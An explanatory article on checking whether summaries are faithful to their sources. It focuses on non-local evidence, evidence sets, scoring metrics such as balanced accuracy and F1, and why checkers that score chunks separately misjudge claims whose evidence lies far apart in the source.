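# Non-local evidence and the difficulty of checking whether a summary is faithful

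## How a summary is checked against its source

A summary restates the main content of a text, its source, in fewer words. The source may be one document or several. A summary is faithful when the source, taken as a whole, supports everything in it. Language models write fluent summaries, but they sometimes alter facts from the source or add facts it lacks. Researchers therefore compare summaries with their sources claim by claim, where a claim is one checkable statement, usually a sentence or part of one. The person, model or program that does this is called the checker. One sentence of the source is often enough to settle a claim, but other claims depend on facts that are far apart in the source. The evidence for these claims is called non-local.

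### Faithfulness and truth

A statement in a summary can be true but unfaithful to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the vote to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the mayoral election in 2016, but the article does not mention the year. Conversely, a summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful but false.

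A checker can find that a source supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The Goldsmith article supports the claim that Goldsmith will contest the election, because it reports his victory in the party's vote. It contradicts the claim that he is the new mayor, because in the article Boris Johnson still holds the office. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the election takes place in 2016.

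In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) count a summary sentence as supported if it follows logically from the document, and as contradicted if its negation does. A supported sentence therefore need not match the document's wording. For example, one of their documents reports that Eugene was awarded the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, and that Osaka had received the 2007 event in the same way. A summary adds that this was not the first such award, which the document never states but a reader can infer.

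Ding and colleagues also divide the "neither" group into sentences that are fabricated and sentences that follow from the document once the reader adds outside knowledge. For example, a source reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters golf tournament six times. The reader has to know that the jacket is awarded for winning the Masters. Under the strict definition, which requires the source alone to support the summary, the Masters sentence is unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions if they make a better summary, while Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, count accurate additions as inconsistencies.

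The two groups differ less in practice than in principle, at least for older models. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to read 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four models. The annotators found unsupported material in 73% to 79% of each model's summaries, and more than 90% of the material that came from outside the article was also wrong. Newer models do much better. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences, mostly by recent models, and judged 74% faithful, 15% unfaithful and 9% dependent on outside knowledge. They judged about 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful.

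### Splitting a summary into claims

A summary is usually considered unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. That verdict doesn't show where the error is, and a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported statements. Many checking methods therefore begin by splitting the text.

*MiniCheck* (2024) contains a typical case. A summary sentence reports that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, and that experts disagree. It splits into four claims:

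- some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control;
- some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control;
- experts disagree about weather;
- experts disagree about labour problems.

In the interview that the sentence summarises, the critic of the airlines accepts weather as an excuse but not labour problems. The claim about experts and weather therefore does not match the interview, which makes the whole sentence unfaithful even though its other three parts are accurate.

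Language models now do much of this splitting. In the evaluation for *MaxIM* (2026), one model breaks a passage into claims and another compares each claim with the source. The first model is instructed to put a single fact in each claim, replace pronouns with nouns so that the claim makes sense alone, and leave nothing out.

Splitting a summary too finely can also remove a claim that needs checking. If "Profits fell because the factory closed" is split into "profits fell" and "the factory closed", it loses the word "because", which a careless summariser is most likely to have invented. The splitting rules in *LOOMSUM* (2026) therefore keep a figure and its interpretation together wherever the summary asserts a link between them, such as a cause or a consequence. Under the guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a split is likewise faulty if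 it drops a causal, temporal or comparative relation.

Splitting a sentence into parts may not make verdicts more accurate. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, it raised GPT-4's average score by 0.3 percentage points and changed the scores of seven smaller checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Those experiments did not test claims whose evidence was widely separated, so they don't show whether splitting helps with such claims. Splitting does let the user see which part of a sentence failed the check.

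### Three kinds of checker

The oldest way to check a summary is to have a person read the source. Researchers generally treat human judgment as the gold standard, but Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) point out in *LongDocFACTScore* that it is slow and expensive, especially for long documents. Ding and colleagues found that their annotators spent more time locating the relevant passage than on any other part of the work, and they built a tool that highlights likely passages.

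Human verdicts also have faults. Bishop and colleagues recruited six experts to judge summaries of scientific articles, three for each of two collections. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, their agreement was 0.76 on individual summary sentences for biomedical articles and 0.54 on those for preprints, mostly in physics. For each sentence, the experts saw only two short extracts from the article, which a program had picked for their similarity to the sentence. Their labels therefore record whether the extracts support the sentence, rather than whether the full article does.

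Another problem is that annotators who give one verdict for a whole summary seem to approve it when most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence in four public datasets, and compared the results with the human verdicts already in the data. In two datasets, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence judgments better than they matched the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. This was true for all five models in those datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. Humans had also approved some summaries in which all five models objected to the same sentence. A reviewer checked 78 such sentences against their sources and found 61 of them unfaithful. This affects automatic checkers too, because they are usually scored against human verdicts.

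The second kind of checker is a small model trained to recognise when one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. In the standard task, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis, each usually one sentence, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. With the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, these outcomes correspond to the three verdicts, though many checkers merge "contradicted" and "neither" into "unsupported". In a promising early result, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between entailment scores and human judgments of faithfulness, compared with at most 0.20 for ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap between a summary and a reference summary.

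A large language model is the third kind, and it needs no special training for the task. The user gives it the source, the claim and a definition of the verdicts, and asks for a decision. The main drawback is cost. The largest *MiniCheck* model, a small checker with 770 million parameters, came within a point of GPT-4 on a test of about 13,000 claims. Running the test cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

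A model can answer from what it learned in training as well as from the text it is given, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. This is useful in a chatbot, but a checker has to judge by the source alone. Ding and colleagues tested large models on sentences that need outside knowledge, and the models mostly judged them faithful. The researchers think this is probably because the models did not detect that they were using knowledge from outside the document.

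### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 Gemini tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own answer.

Early checkers could read only short texts. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) introduced FactCC, which takes a source and a claim and labels the claim consistent or inconsistent. FactCC builds on BERT, a language model, and the source and claim together must fit within BERT's limit of 512 tokens, roughly 300 to 400 words. The biomedical articles in the study by Bishop and colleagues averaged 3,209 tokens, and the preprints averaged 6,515.

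The limit came from self-attention, the central operation of a transformer model, which relates every token to every other token. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) explains that the computation required therefore grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling the text quadruples the computation, and going from 512 tokens to 6,515 would multiply it by about 160. The paper introduced a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to length, but most checkers of the time did not use it.

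Researchers worked around the limit in ways that changed the task. The simplest was to cut the source off where the window ended. Bishop and colleagues report that checkers built on such models discarded more than half of a long source on average, so they could not find support for a claim drawn from the end of an article. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) replaced the source with a short "oracle" summary of it for one entailment checker. The checker then compared one summary with another, and could find no support for a faithful claim if the oracle summary omitted the fact.

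Context windows are now far larger. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. That is enough for about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and most sources are much shorter. But Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, so a model may have the whole source in its window and still miss a sentence it needs to check the summary.

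### Scoring a checker

Researchers test a checker by running it on claims that people have already judged and counting how often the verdicts match. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when unfaithful claims are rare.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful, close to the rate Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5. One checker approves every claim. Another catches 45 of the 60 unfaithful claims but wrongly flags 94 of the 940 faithful ones.

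| | Approves everything | Catches 45 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 0% | 45.2% |

By plain accuracy the useless checker wins. Balanced accuracy corrects this by scoring the two groups of claims separately and averaging the results:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful claims approved + share of unfaithful claims caught)

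The checker that approves every summary scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing. The other checker scores ½ × (90% + 75%) = 82.5%.

The F1 score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker catches, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 45 out of 139, or about 32%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

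This gives about 45%. The score is low because two out of three alarms are false, which balanced accuracy does not show. F1 also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. If half of the 1,000 claims were unfaithful and the checker behaved the same way, its balanced accuracy would still be 82.5%, but its F1 would rise to 81%. The score also changes with the group it is calculated for. In the original example, the checker that approves everything would get an F1 of 97% on the faithful claims.

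Real test sets are just as unbalanced. In the six that Laban and colleagues combined, the share of faithful summaries ranges from under 7% to 90.6%. A checker could reach over 90% accuracy on the set at either extreme by giving the same answer every time, so they adopted balanced accuracy as their main measure.

Real checkers can also come close to approving everything. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, 90% of the sentences flagged by the language model DeepSeek-V3 were unfaithful, but it caught only 21% of all unfaithful sentences, for a balanced accuracy of 60.4%. GPT-5 caught 71%, for a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. A version of *MiniCheck* with 7 billion parameters scored only 60.8%, although its smaller predecessor had nearly matched GPT-4 on other data. The comparison may favor GPT-5 somewhat, since it was one of five models whose disagreements prompted the annotators to review their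 labels.

Scores like these also depend on where the evidence lies. The ten datasets behind the *MiniCheck* results include claims that need several sentences of the source, but none that require evidence from widely separated places. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, note that a summary of a long text may condense information scattered over thousands of tokens. A sentence about why a character in a novel left home might depend on a letter in the second chapter and a confession in the twentieth, so that no single passage would settle the claim for a person or model checking it.

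## When one sentence rests on passages far apart

In an invented example, an annual report lists a company's revenue as 40 million for 2023 on page 3 and 52 million for 2024 on page 41. A note on page 88 corrects the 2024 figure to 38 million. A summary of the report contains the sentence "Revenue rose 30%".

A reader who has seen only pages 3 and 41 will approve this sentence, because 52 is 30% more than 40. They will reject it if they also read page 88, because revenue fell by 5%, from 40 million to 38 million. No single page is enough to find the error, because page 3 has no figure for 2024 and page 88 has none for 2023.

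### Evidence sets

An evidence set is a group of source passages that together settle whether the source supports or contradicts a claim, and that would not settle it if any passage were missing. Pages 3 and 88 form an evidence set for the claim about revenue. Page 41 is not part of the set because the correction replaces the figure printed there.

The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check 185,445 short claims against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. For each verdict of "supported" or "refuted", the annotators recorded the sentences they relied on and considered whether those sentences alone justified it. They had to combine several sentences for 16.8% of the claims, and for 12.2% the evidence came from more than one article.

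Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, defined this more strictly. Their groups must fully support the claim, contain nothing redundant and have as few passages as possible. They leave contradiction aside, though they expect the same concepts to apply to it with minor changes. The revenue example shows that one of their assumptions would have to change, namely that a group that supports a claim still supports it after more passages are added. Pages 3 and 41 support a 30% rise, but they no longer do once page 88 is added. A group therefore settles a claim only if nothing else in the source overturns the verdict.

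One claim can have several evidence sets. Suppose a claim combines two facts, and the source states the first in three places and the second in four. Any statement of the first fact can be paired with any statement of the second, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 evidence sets. A checker has to find only one, so repetition in the source makes checking easier. An extreme case in *FEVER* is the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor. An expert annotator told to find all possible evidence added 34 sentences, most from lists of his films.

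Evidence is non-local when no short window of the source contains a complete evidence set. The distance from the first passage of an evidence set to the last gives its length, and the shortest evidence set determines how much continuous text a checker must read:

span of a claim = the smallest value, over all its evidence sets, of (end of last passage − start of first passage)

A claim's evidence is non-local for a window of *w* tokens if its span is greater than *w*. Evidence in two neighbouring paragraphs is therefore non-local for a checker that reads one sentence at a time, but local for one that reads whole pages. The evidence for the revenue claim spans 86 pages, or about 43,000 tokens at 500 tokens a page. That is about 84 times the 512-token limit of early checkers such as FactCC, but only about 4% of a million-token context window.

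It is hard to be certain that evidence is non-local, because one overlooked sentence might settle the claim. According to Li and colleagues, people are good at finding one plausible evidence set but struggle to find all of them. The ordinary annotators of *FEVER* found only 72% of the evidence sentences that the experts found. Li and colleagues also prove that the search is NP-hard for programs, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of passages grows. A source of 1,000 sentences contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

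Published estimates of the share of non-local claims may therefore be somewhat too high. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether invented backstories for characters were consistent with the novels those characters came from. They report that 88% of their examples require non-local evidence. Their annotators had read each book several times, which should have limited any overestimate.

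### Scope and dispersion

The length of a source is a poor guide to how hard a claim is to check. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two other properties, scope and dispersion. Scope is the least amount of information needed to check the claim, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find.

They illustrate scope and dispersion with questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. Answering a question about the city's estimated population requires one small, easily found piece of text, so scope and dispersion are both low. Counting the syllables in the article requires all of the text, but none of it is hard to find, so scope is high and dispersion is low. To find out whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy, a reader must find at least two separate places in the text, which raises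 dispersion. Scope and dispersion are both high for the question of what makes the city prominent in the world, because the answer draws on much of the article and no heading marks the relevant parts.

Dispersion can be high because the information is obscure, sparse, or not repeated in the source. All three could apply to the correction on page 88. It would be obscure if the note mentioned only "the figure in section 4" without using the word "revenue". It would be sparse if the two relevant lines were among a hundred pages about other things. If the correction appears only once, a checker that misses it there will not find it elsewhere in the source.

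Goldman and colleagues keep these definitions deliberately loose. They set no unit for the amount of information, and they describe their own placement of existing tests on the two scales as subjective. Neither property is quite the same as non-locality. Dispersion is high for a single obscure sentence, although that evidence is local, and low for the syllable count, which can't be done from any short window.

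Laws are a clear case of low scope with high dispersion, because a rule in one place often depends on a definition or condition in another. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, builds sets of questions about Danish and Polish laws around such cross-references. In its illustration, one passage provides for the police to be reimbursed for costs in the cases covered by paragraph 4(1), which concerns officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault. A summary might state that the police recover their costs when an officer fails training in this way. Each passage is short, but only the two together support that sentence.

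Jalocha and Michelsen argue that their questions have low scope because most concern one short passage, and over 80% depend on only one cross-reference. As for dispersion, the relevant passages are a tiny part of documents at least 32,000 tokens long, and the authors found no restatements of the same rule elsewhere. The information is also obscure, because a reader must resolve the reference to understand the passage. It could be more obscure, since even a simple program can detect an explicit phrase such as "paragraph 4(1)", while a novel has nothing like it to mark the connection between a letter and a later confession. The authors judged that about 80% of a random sample of their questions required the second passage, but neither has legal training.

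### Long sources, paraphrase and interpretation

A claim about a very long source can still have local evidence. Goldman and colleagues give the example of using a long financial report to find how much a company earned in 2015. Once a checker finds the right line, it can ignore the rest of the report. Researchers call tests of this kind "needle in a haystack", and a model can pass them by finding one sentence, without being able to combine several. Evidence can also be non-local when the sources are short, as when a claim rests on two Wikipedia introductions and the checker reads one article at a time.

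Heavy paraphrase is a separate difficulty. One of the sentences that support "Akshay Kumar is an actor" states that he starred in a comedy in 2000. That sentence proves the claim on its own, but a checker that looks for matching words might miss it because it doesn't contain the word "actor".

Some claims remain open even after a reader has collected all the evidence. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), a study of true and false claims about recent novels, includes the claim that a manor in Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* is home to the "benevolent" ghost of a woman named Clover. The book never describes her as benevolent, but she plays music to cheer up her granddaughter, keeps her company and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. The human reader considered this enough to support the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the study, rejected it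 on the grounds that Clover was sometimes helpful but the text did not establish that she was entirely benevolent.

Copying all the relevant passages onto one page and giving it to several careful readers can separate the two difficulties. If the readers agree, the problem was the distance between passages. If they still disagree, the claim requires interpretation, and a better search of the source won't resolve it. The annotators of *PRELUDE* knew their books well and reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the unresolved cases to different readings of a character, ambiguities left by the novelist, or fuzzy logic.

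### Chains

In a chain, the reader needs one fact to know where to look for the next. Researchers call claims that rest on such a chain multi-hop. *FEVER* gives the example "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." The claim does not name the county, so a reader has to learn from the article on the riots that they took place in Los Angeles County, and then check in the article on that county that it is the most populous in the country.

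Karpinska and colleagues have a longer chain from Kristen Perrin's novel *How to Solve Your Own Murder*. The claim, which is true, is that "Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child and disappeared in 1966." The chapters set in 1966 establish that Emily was pregnant but leave two possible fathers, John and Lord Gravesdown. The rest of the proof runs through two more generations:

1. Emily's baby, Laura, was adopted.
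2. Laura grew up and had a daughter, Annie.
3. In the present-day part of the book, John tells Annie that he is her grandfather.

John's remark is about Annie, and a reader can connect it to Emily's pregnancy only by knowing that Annie's mother was Emily's baby. Gemini Pro 1.5, a model from 2024, rejected the claim on the grounds that the book never explicitly names the father and hints at both men. That is a fair description of the 1966 chapters, but the decisive conversation takes place decades later and is about a different person, so a search for passages about Emily's pregnancy would probably lead to the same mistake.

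### Comparisons and totals

A comparison, such as the revenue claim, relies on two facts. The checker can find them in either order, unlike the links of a chain. From the word "rose", the checker already knows to look for an earlier figure and a later one.

Totals depend on more of the source. To check that sales fell in nine of a company's twelve regions, a checker needs the result for every region, and a single missing or misread entry can change the answer. The evidence is local if the source states the total or lists all twelve results in one table. If each region has its own chapter, the evidence is spread through most of the report.

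The work can also grow faster than the amount of evidence. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) shows this with 20 tasks adapted from *Oolong* (2025), a test of how well models combine information from across a long input. The adapted tasks require a list of every pair of entries that meets some condition, so the work grows with the square of the number of entries. Many other questions about pairs can be answered by going through the entries one by one. For example, counting the people in each office is enough to work out how many pairs of employees share an office, since five people always make ten pairs.

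Checking a summary could require similar work. If the summary states that exactly two of a firm's twelve contracts conflict with each other, the checker has only twelve contracts to read but may have to make 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 comparisons. With 120 contracts, there would be 7,140.

### Facts that a later passage changes

A later passage in a source can revise or qualify an earlier one. A company restates its accounts, a witness withdraws a statement, or a law sets out a rule in one section and an exception in another. In these cases the first passage looks like complete evidence, so the reader sees no reason to continue. This makes the revenue claim easier to misjudge than an ordinary comparison, because a checker that stops at page 41 already has two clear figures and a correct calculation.

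Repetition can mislead a checker here, though it usually helps. If the report repeats the 52 million figure in the chairman's letter, a chart and a table, the checker will see the wrong number four times and the correction once. The right verdict depends on which passage has authority over the others, and counting matching passages does not show that.

Strictly, later text could correct any group of passages, as page 95 could correct page 88. Readers deal with this by accepting a statement unless they find a reason to reject it. Yu and colleagues made this an explicit rule for fiction. Their annotators had to treat what a character says as fact unless the book later reveals it as a deception. Without that rule, an annotator could dismiss any contradiction as a lie.

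A later passage does not always change the verdict on a claim. In Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect*, a publisher named Wyatt apologises to the narrator, Ernest, for a bad review that everyone at that point attributes to the novelist McTavish. Readers later learn that Ernest's agent was responsible for it. Karpinska and colleagues include the true claim that Wyatt apologises because he believes McTavish left the review. GPT-4o rejected the claim and cited the later revelation, but the revelation does not change what Wyatt believed when he apologised. A checker has to find the later passage and also work out which moment the claim describes.

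### Claims that something never happened

A single passage can prove that an event happened, but proving that it never happened generally requires the whole source. Query complexity theory, the study of how much of an input a program must read to compute an answer, formalizes this difference. Kothari (2015), in *Nearly optimal separations between communication (or query) complexity and partitions*, defines a certificate as a set of input positions and their values that determines the answer regardless of the rest of the input.

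To apply this to a summary, divide the source into *n* passages. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if passage *i* reports the event and 0 if it does not. The event occurs in the source if at least one value is 1:

occurs = *x*₁ OR *x*₂ OR … OR *x*ₙ

If passage 7 reports the event, then *x*₇ = 1 is a certificate of size one, and the other passages no longer matter. Now suppose that every value is 0 and that a checker has read all the passages except one. A second source could have the same text in those passages but report the event in the remaining one. The correct answers for the two sources differ, but the checker can't yet tell which source it has. It can't be certain until it has read all *n* passages, so the smallest certificate for "never" has size *n*.

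Claims that use words such as "only", "first" and "exactly" raise the same problem. If a summary states that a company had exactly three chief executives in a decade, three passages can show that there were at least three, but a checker has to read the rest of the source to rule out a fourth.

By contrast, one exception is enough to disprove a false "never" claim. Karpinska and colleagues give an example from the same train mystery: "None of the writers on the train went to the Gorge excursion." The writers at the festival on board did stay behind, and Claude 3 Opus accepted the claim based on a passage that seemed to support it. But Juliet, who is also an accomplished writer, went on the trip. To recognize her as an exception, a reader must connect her presence on the excursion with what the book reveals about her career.

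The mathematical argument assumes that any passage might report the event, regardless of what the others contain. Real sources sometimes rule this out by stating that the company has never paid a dividend, or by including a complete list of payments. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a list can show something is absent only if it is complete and covers everything the question asks about. For example, a full index of a conference's papers can prove that no title contains a certain phrase, but the top 20 search results can't, and neither can a full index of the main track if the question concerns all tracks.

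Language models often miss this difference. Min and colleagues gave three models pairs of questions with identical facts. In one version the evidence was complete and the correct answer was "no", while in the other it was partial and the correct answer was "unknown". With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" to both in 57% of the pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68% and Gemma-4-12B in 98%. When the prompt spelled out the rule, the shares fell to 44%, 19% and 62%. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. The result still matters for summaries, because a checker that sees only selected passages always has partial evidence. *AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests that models find this difficult because they can't direct their attention to information that is missing from a document.

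Many fabricated claims raise the same problem, even without the word "never". When a summary adds a detail that the source neither supports nor contradicts, no evidence set exists, so *FEVER* has no evidence sentences for claims with the verdict "not enough info". To be certain that a detail is fabricated, a checker must confirm that nothing in the source supports it. In practice, people search only the likely places, which is reasonable for a well-organised report but riskier for a novel.

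### Themes

Some claims describe a whole source, for example that a novel is about guilt or that a report is optimistic. *NarraBench* (2025), a framework for testing how well models understand stories, distinguishes features by scale. A conversation between two characters is local because it happens at one point in the text. Suspense depends on a sequence of events. A character's role is global, so a reader has to work it out from all or a large part of the narrative.

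*PRELUDE* shows how a theme can settle a claim. In one invented backstory, Xiahou Yuan, a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, learns a magical technique for marching at great speed. No event in the plot rules this out, but the annotators rejected it because the novel is largely realistic and never shows a general using magic. The first reason is a judgement about the style of the whole book, and the second is a claim that something never happens in it.

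Themes have a large scope, but missing some of the evidence matters less for a theme than for a total. Dozens of scenes may support the description of a novel as realistic, with none of them essential, so a checker that misses half of them can still reach the right verdict. Knowing when the evidence is complete is much harder for a theme than for a total, because no particular number of scenes makes a novel realistic or a report optimistic. Two readers can also agree about every passage and still disagree about the theme.

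## Why checking one passage at a time goes wrong

Many checkers split the source into chunks, score a claim against each chunk separately and keep the best score. This can work well when one chunk contains a complete evidence set. When the evidence is non-local, no chunk does, so the checker can reach the wrong verdict even if every score is accurate.

### How three checkers score a claim

Laban and colleagues built their checker, SummaC, around a model trained to recognise entailment between single sentences. In pilot tests, such models failed on sources of 50 sentences or more. SummaC therefore splits both the source and the summary into sentences, and the model scores every pair. Each score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the source sentence entails the summary sentence. In the paper's example, a source of four sentences and a summary of three produce twelve scores:

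| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler of SummaC's two versions keeps the highest score in each column and averages the results, which gives 0.67 for this summary. Splitting the text exposed the unfaithful third sentence, whose highest score was only 0.04. An entailment model missed this error when it read the entire source and summary at once, giving a probability of 0.91 that the source entailed the summary.

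AlignScore, a checker from 2023, cuts the source into larger chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*).

The largest model in the *MiniCheck* paper reads the source in chunks of about 500 words. It judges each summary sentence separately and approves the sentence if its highest score from any chunk is above 0.5.

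Larger chunks help when the evidence lies in neighbouring sentences. *MiniCheck* tested SummaC by comparing claims with paragraphs instead of single sentences, because most of the claims needed evidence from several sentences, and SummaC's results improved. But the evidence for the revenue claim in the annual report spans about 43,000 tokens, so a 500-word chunk is no better than a single sentence.

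### The highest-score rule

All three checkers use the same rule to combine the scores for one claim. If *s*(chunk, claim) is the score of a claim against one chunk, then for a source of *n* chunks:

score(claim) = the highest of *s*(chunk₁, claim), *s*(chunk₂, claim), …, *s*(chunkₙ, claim)

The checker approves the claim if this score is above a threshold. With perfectly accurate scores, approval would mean that at least one chunk supports the claim, but a claim is faithful only if the source as a whole supports it. So even with perfect scores, the checker can reject a faithful claim because no single chunk supports it, or approve an unfaithful claim that one chunk supports but the rest of the source overturns.

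*MiniCheck* explicitly assumes that a single document is enough to confirm each supported claim. It suggests joining documents where that fails, but the researchers found no need for this in any of their ten datasets. Those datasets were an easy test because their sources are short. The average test-set source has fewer than 600 words in six of them and at most about 1,840 words, or four chunks, in the other four.

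The *MiniCheck* models also score only whether a chunk supports a claim, because contradictions were rare in the researchers' data. A chunk that contradicts the claim therefore counts the same as an unrelated one.

### A true claim rejected and a false one approved

In the annual report, page 3 gives revenue of 40 million for 2023, page 41 gives 52 million for 2024, and page 88 corrects the 2024 figure to 38 million. Suppose that each page is one chunk and that a model gives these invented scores:

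| Claim | Faithful? | Page 3 | Page 41 | Page 88 | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 revenue was 40 million | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 2024 revenue was 52 million | No | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Revenue fell 5% | Yes | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the highest-score rule gives the right verdict only on the first claim. It rejects "Revenue fell 5%", which only pages 3 and 88 together support. This verdict is wrong even though the model correctly gives each page a low score, since no page supports the claim alone.

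The rule also approves "2024 revenue was 52 million", because page 41 contains that figure. Page 88 scores 0.02, as an unrelated page might, and the calculation never compares it with page 41. This error is probably rarer than the first, since it requires a source that revises or qualifies itself. But it may do more harm, because people are more likely to recheck a claim the checker flagged than one it approved.

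The checker would correctly reject "Revenue rose 30%", but only because it would reject any percentage. A checker that rejects every comparison between distant pages catches all the false ones, but its balanced accuracy on such claims is only 50%.

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) discusses a real summary with an error like the one about the 52 million. The summary, written by GPT-3.5, calls Starrett Blade, the hero of a science-fiction story, a space pirate. The story opens with Blade trapped by the feared pirate Devil Garrett, in a sentence that a careless reader could take to mean that both men are pirates. Later passages show that Blade hunts pirates. Of the 11 checkers in the study, which included Gemini, only GPT-4o and one of the researchers' own methods caught the mistake. That method also splits the source into segments, so splitting does not always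 hide such an error.

### Other ways of combining the scores

Using the mean or lowest score instead of the highest does not solve the problem. In the table, the first two claims have the same three scores in a different order, so their means and lowest scores are equal. Any formula that ignores which page produced which score must treat the two claims alike, although only one is faithful.

No formula for combining page scores can verify "Revenue fell 5%" either. A false claim that revenue fell 15% would get roughly the same score on each page, because no single page shows how large the fall was. Scoring the pages separately loses the information needed to tell the two claims apart, before any scores are combined. A checker that retrieves the most relevant pages and then scores each one alone has the same weakness.

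The mean and the lowest score also do badly on claims with local evidence. If one page of a 100-page report scores 0.98 for a claim and every other page scores 0.01, the mean is only 0.02. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary with five faithful sentences, each based on a different document. The summary appears only 20% faithful to each document. The lowest score is even stricter, since a claim passes only if every chunk supports it independently.

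Laban and colleagues compared the three rules on six datasets of news summaries and found that the highest-score rule worked best. SummaC's balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the highest score, 62.8% with the mean and 55.7% with the lowest.

A second version of SummaC uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 bins, and a small trained layer converts the counts into one result. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%. But the bins don't record which source sentence produced which score, so this version would also treat the 40 million and 52 million claims alike. The gain also depended on choosing a separate threshold for each dataset. In the *MiniCheck* tests, which used one fixed threshold, this version scored 62.1% and the simpler one 67.9%.

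A more promising idea is to score contradiction as well as support, since page 88 contradicts the claim of 52 million. When Laban and colleagues added contradiction scores, the version with their best entailment model fell from 74.4% to 74.0%, while versions with two other models gained 0.4 and 1.0 points. Even perfect contradiction scores would only reveal a conflict, because page 41 also contradicts the true claim that 2024 revenue was 38 million. To decide which claim is true, the checker has to connect the two pages and recognise that page 88 corrects page 41.

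Keeping the highest score has another drawback in long sources, because one mistaken high score is enough to approve a false claim. Suppose a model wrongly gives a high score to one irrelevant chunk in 200, and these mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* chunks appears to support a false claim is then:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This rises from 2% for a source of four chunks to 39% for a source of 100. Single scores can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues changed the name Marie Louise to "Mari Louze" in a claim about Napoleon's wife, and AlignScore still gave the claim 0.97. Removing the comma from "2,000 ft" in another claim reduced its score from 0.98 to 0.02, though the meaning stayed the same.

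### A test on eight collections

If non-local evidence is common, a checker that reads the whole source should clearly outperform one that uses the highest-score rule. The strongest evidence against this comes from Wan and colleagues, who found almost no difference. They assembled eight collections of long-document summaries with human labels, 1,020 summaries in all. GPT-4o judged each summary sentence either against the whole source or against each document or section separately. The table shows its balanced accuracy, in percent:

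| Collection | Summaries | Whole source | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (MultiNews) | 90 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
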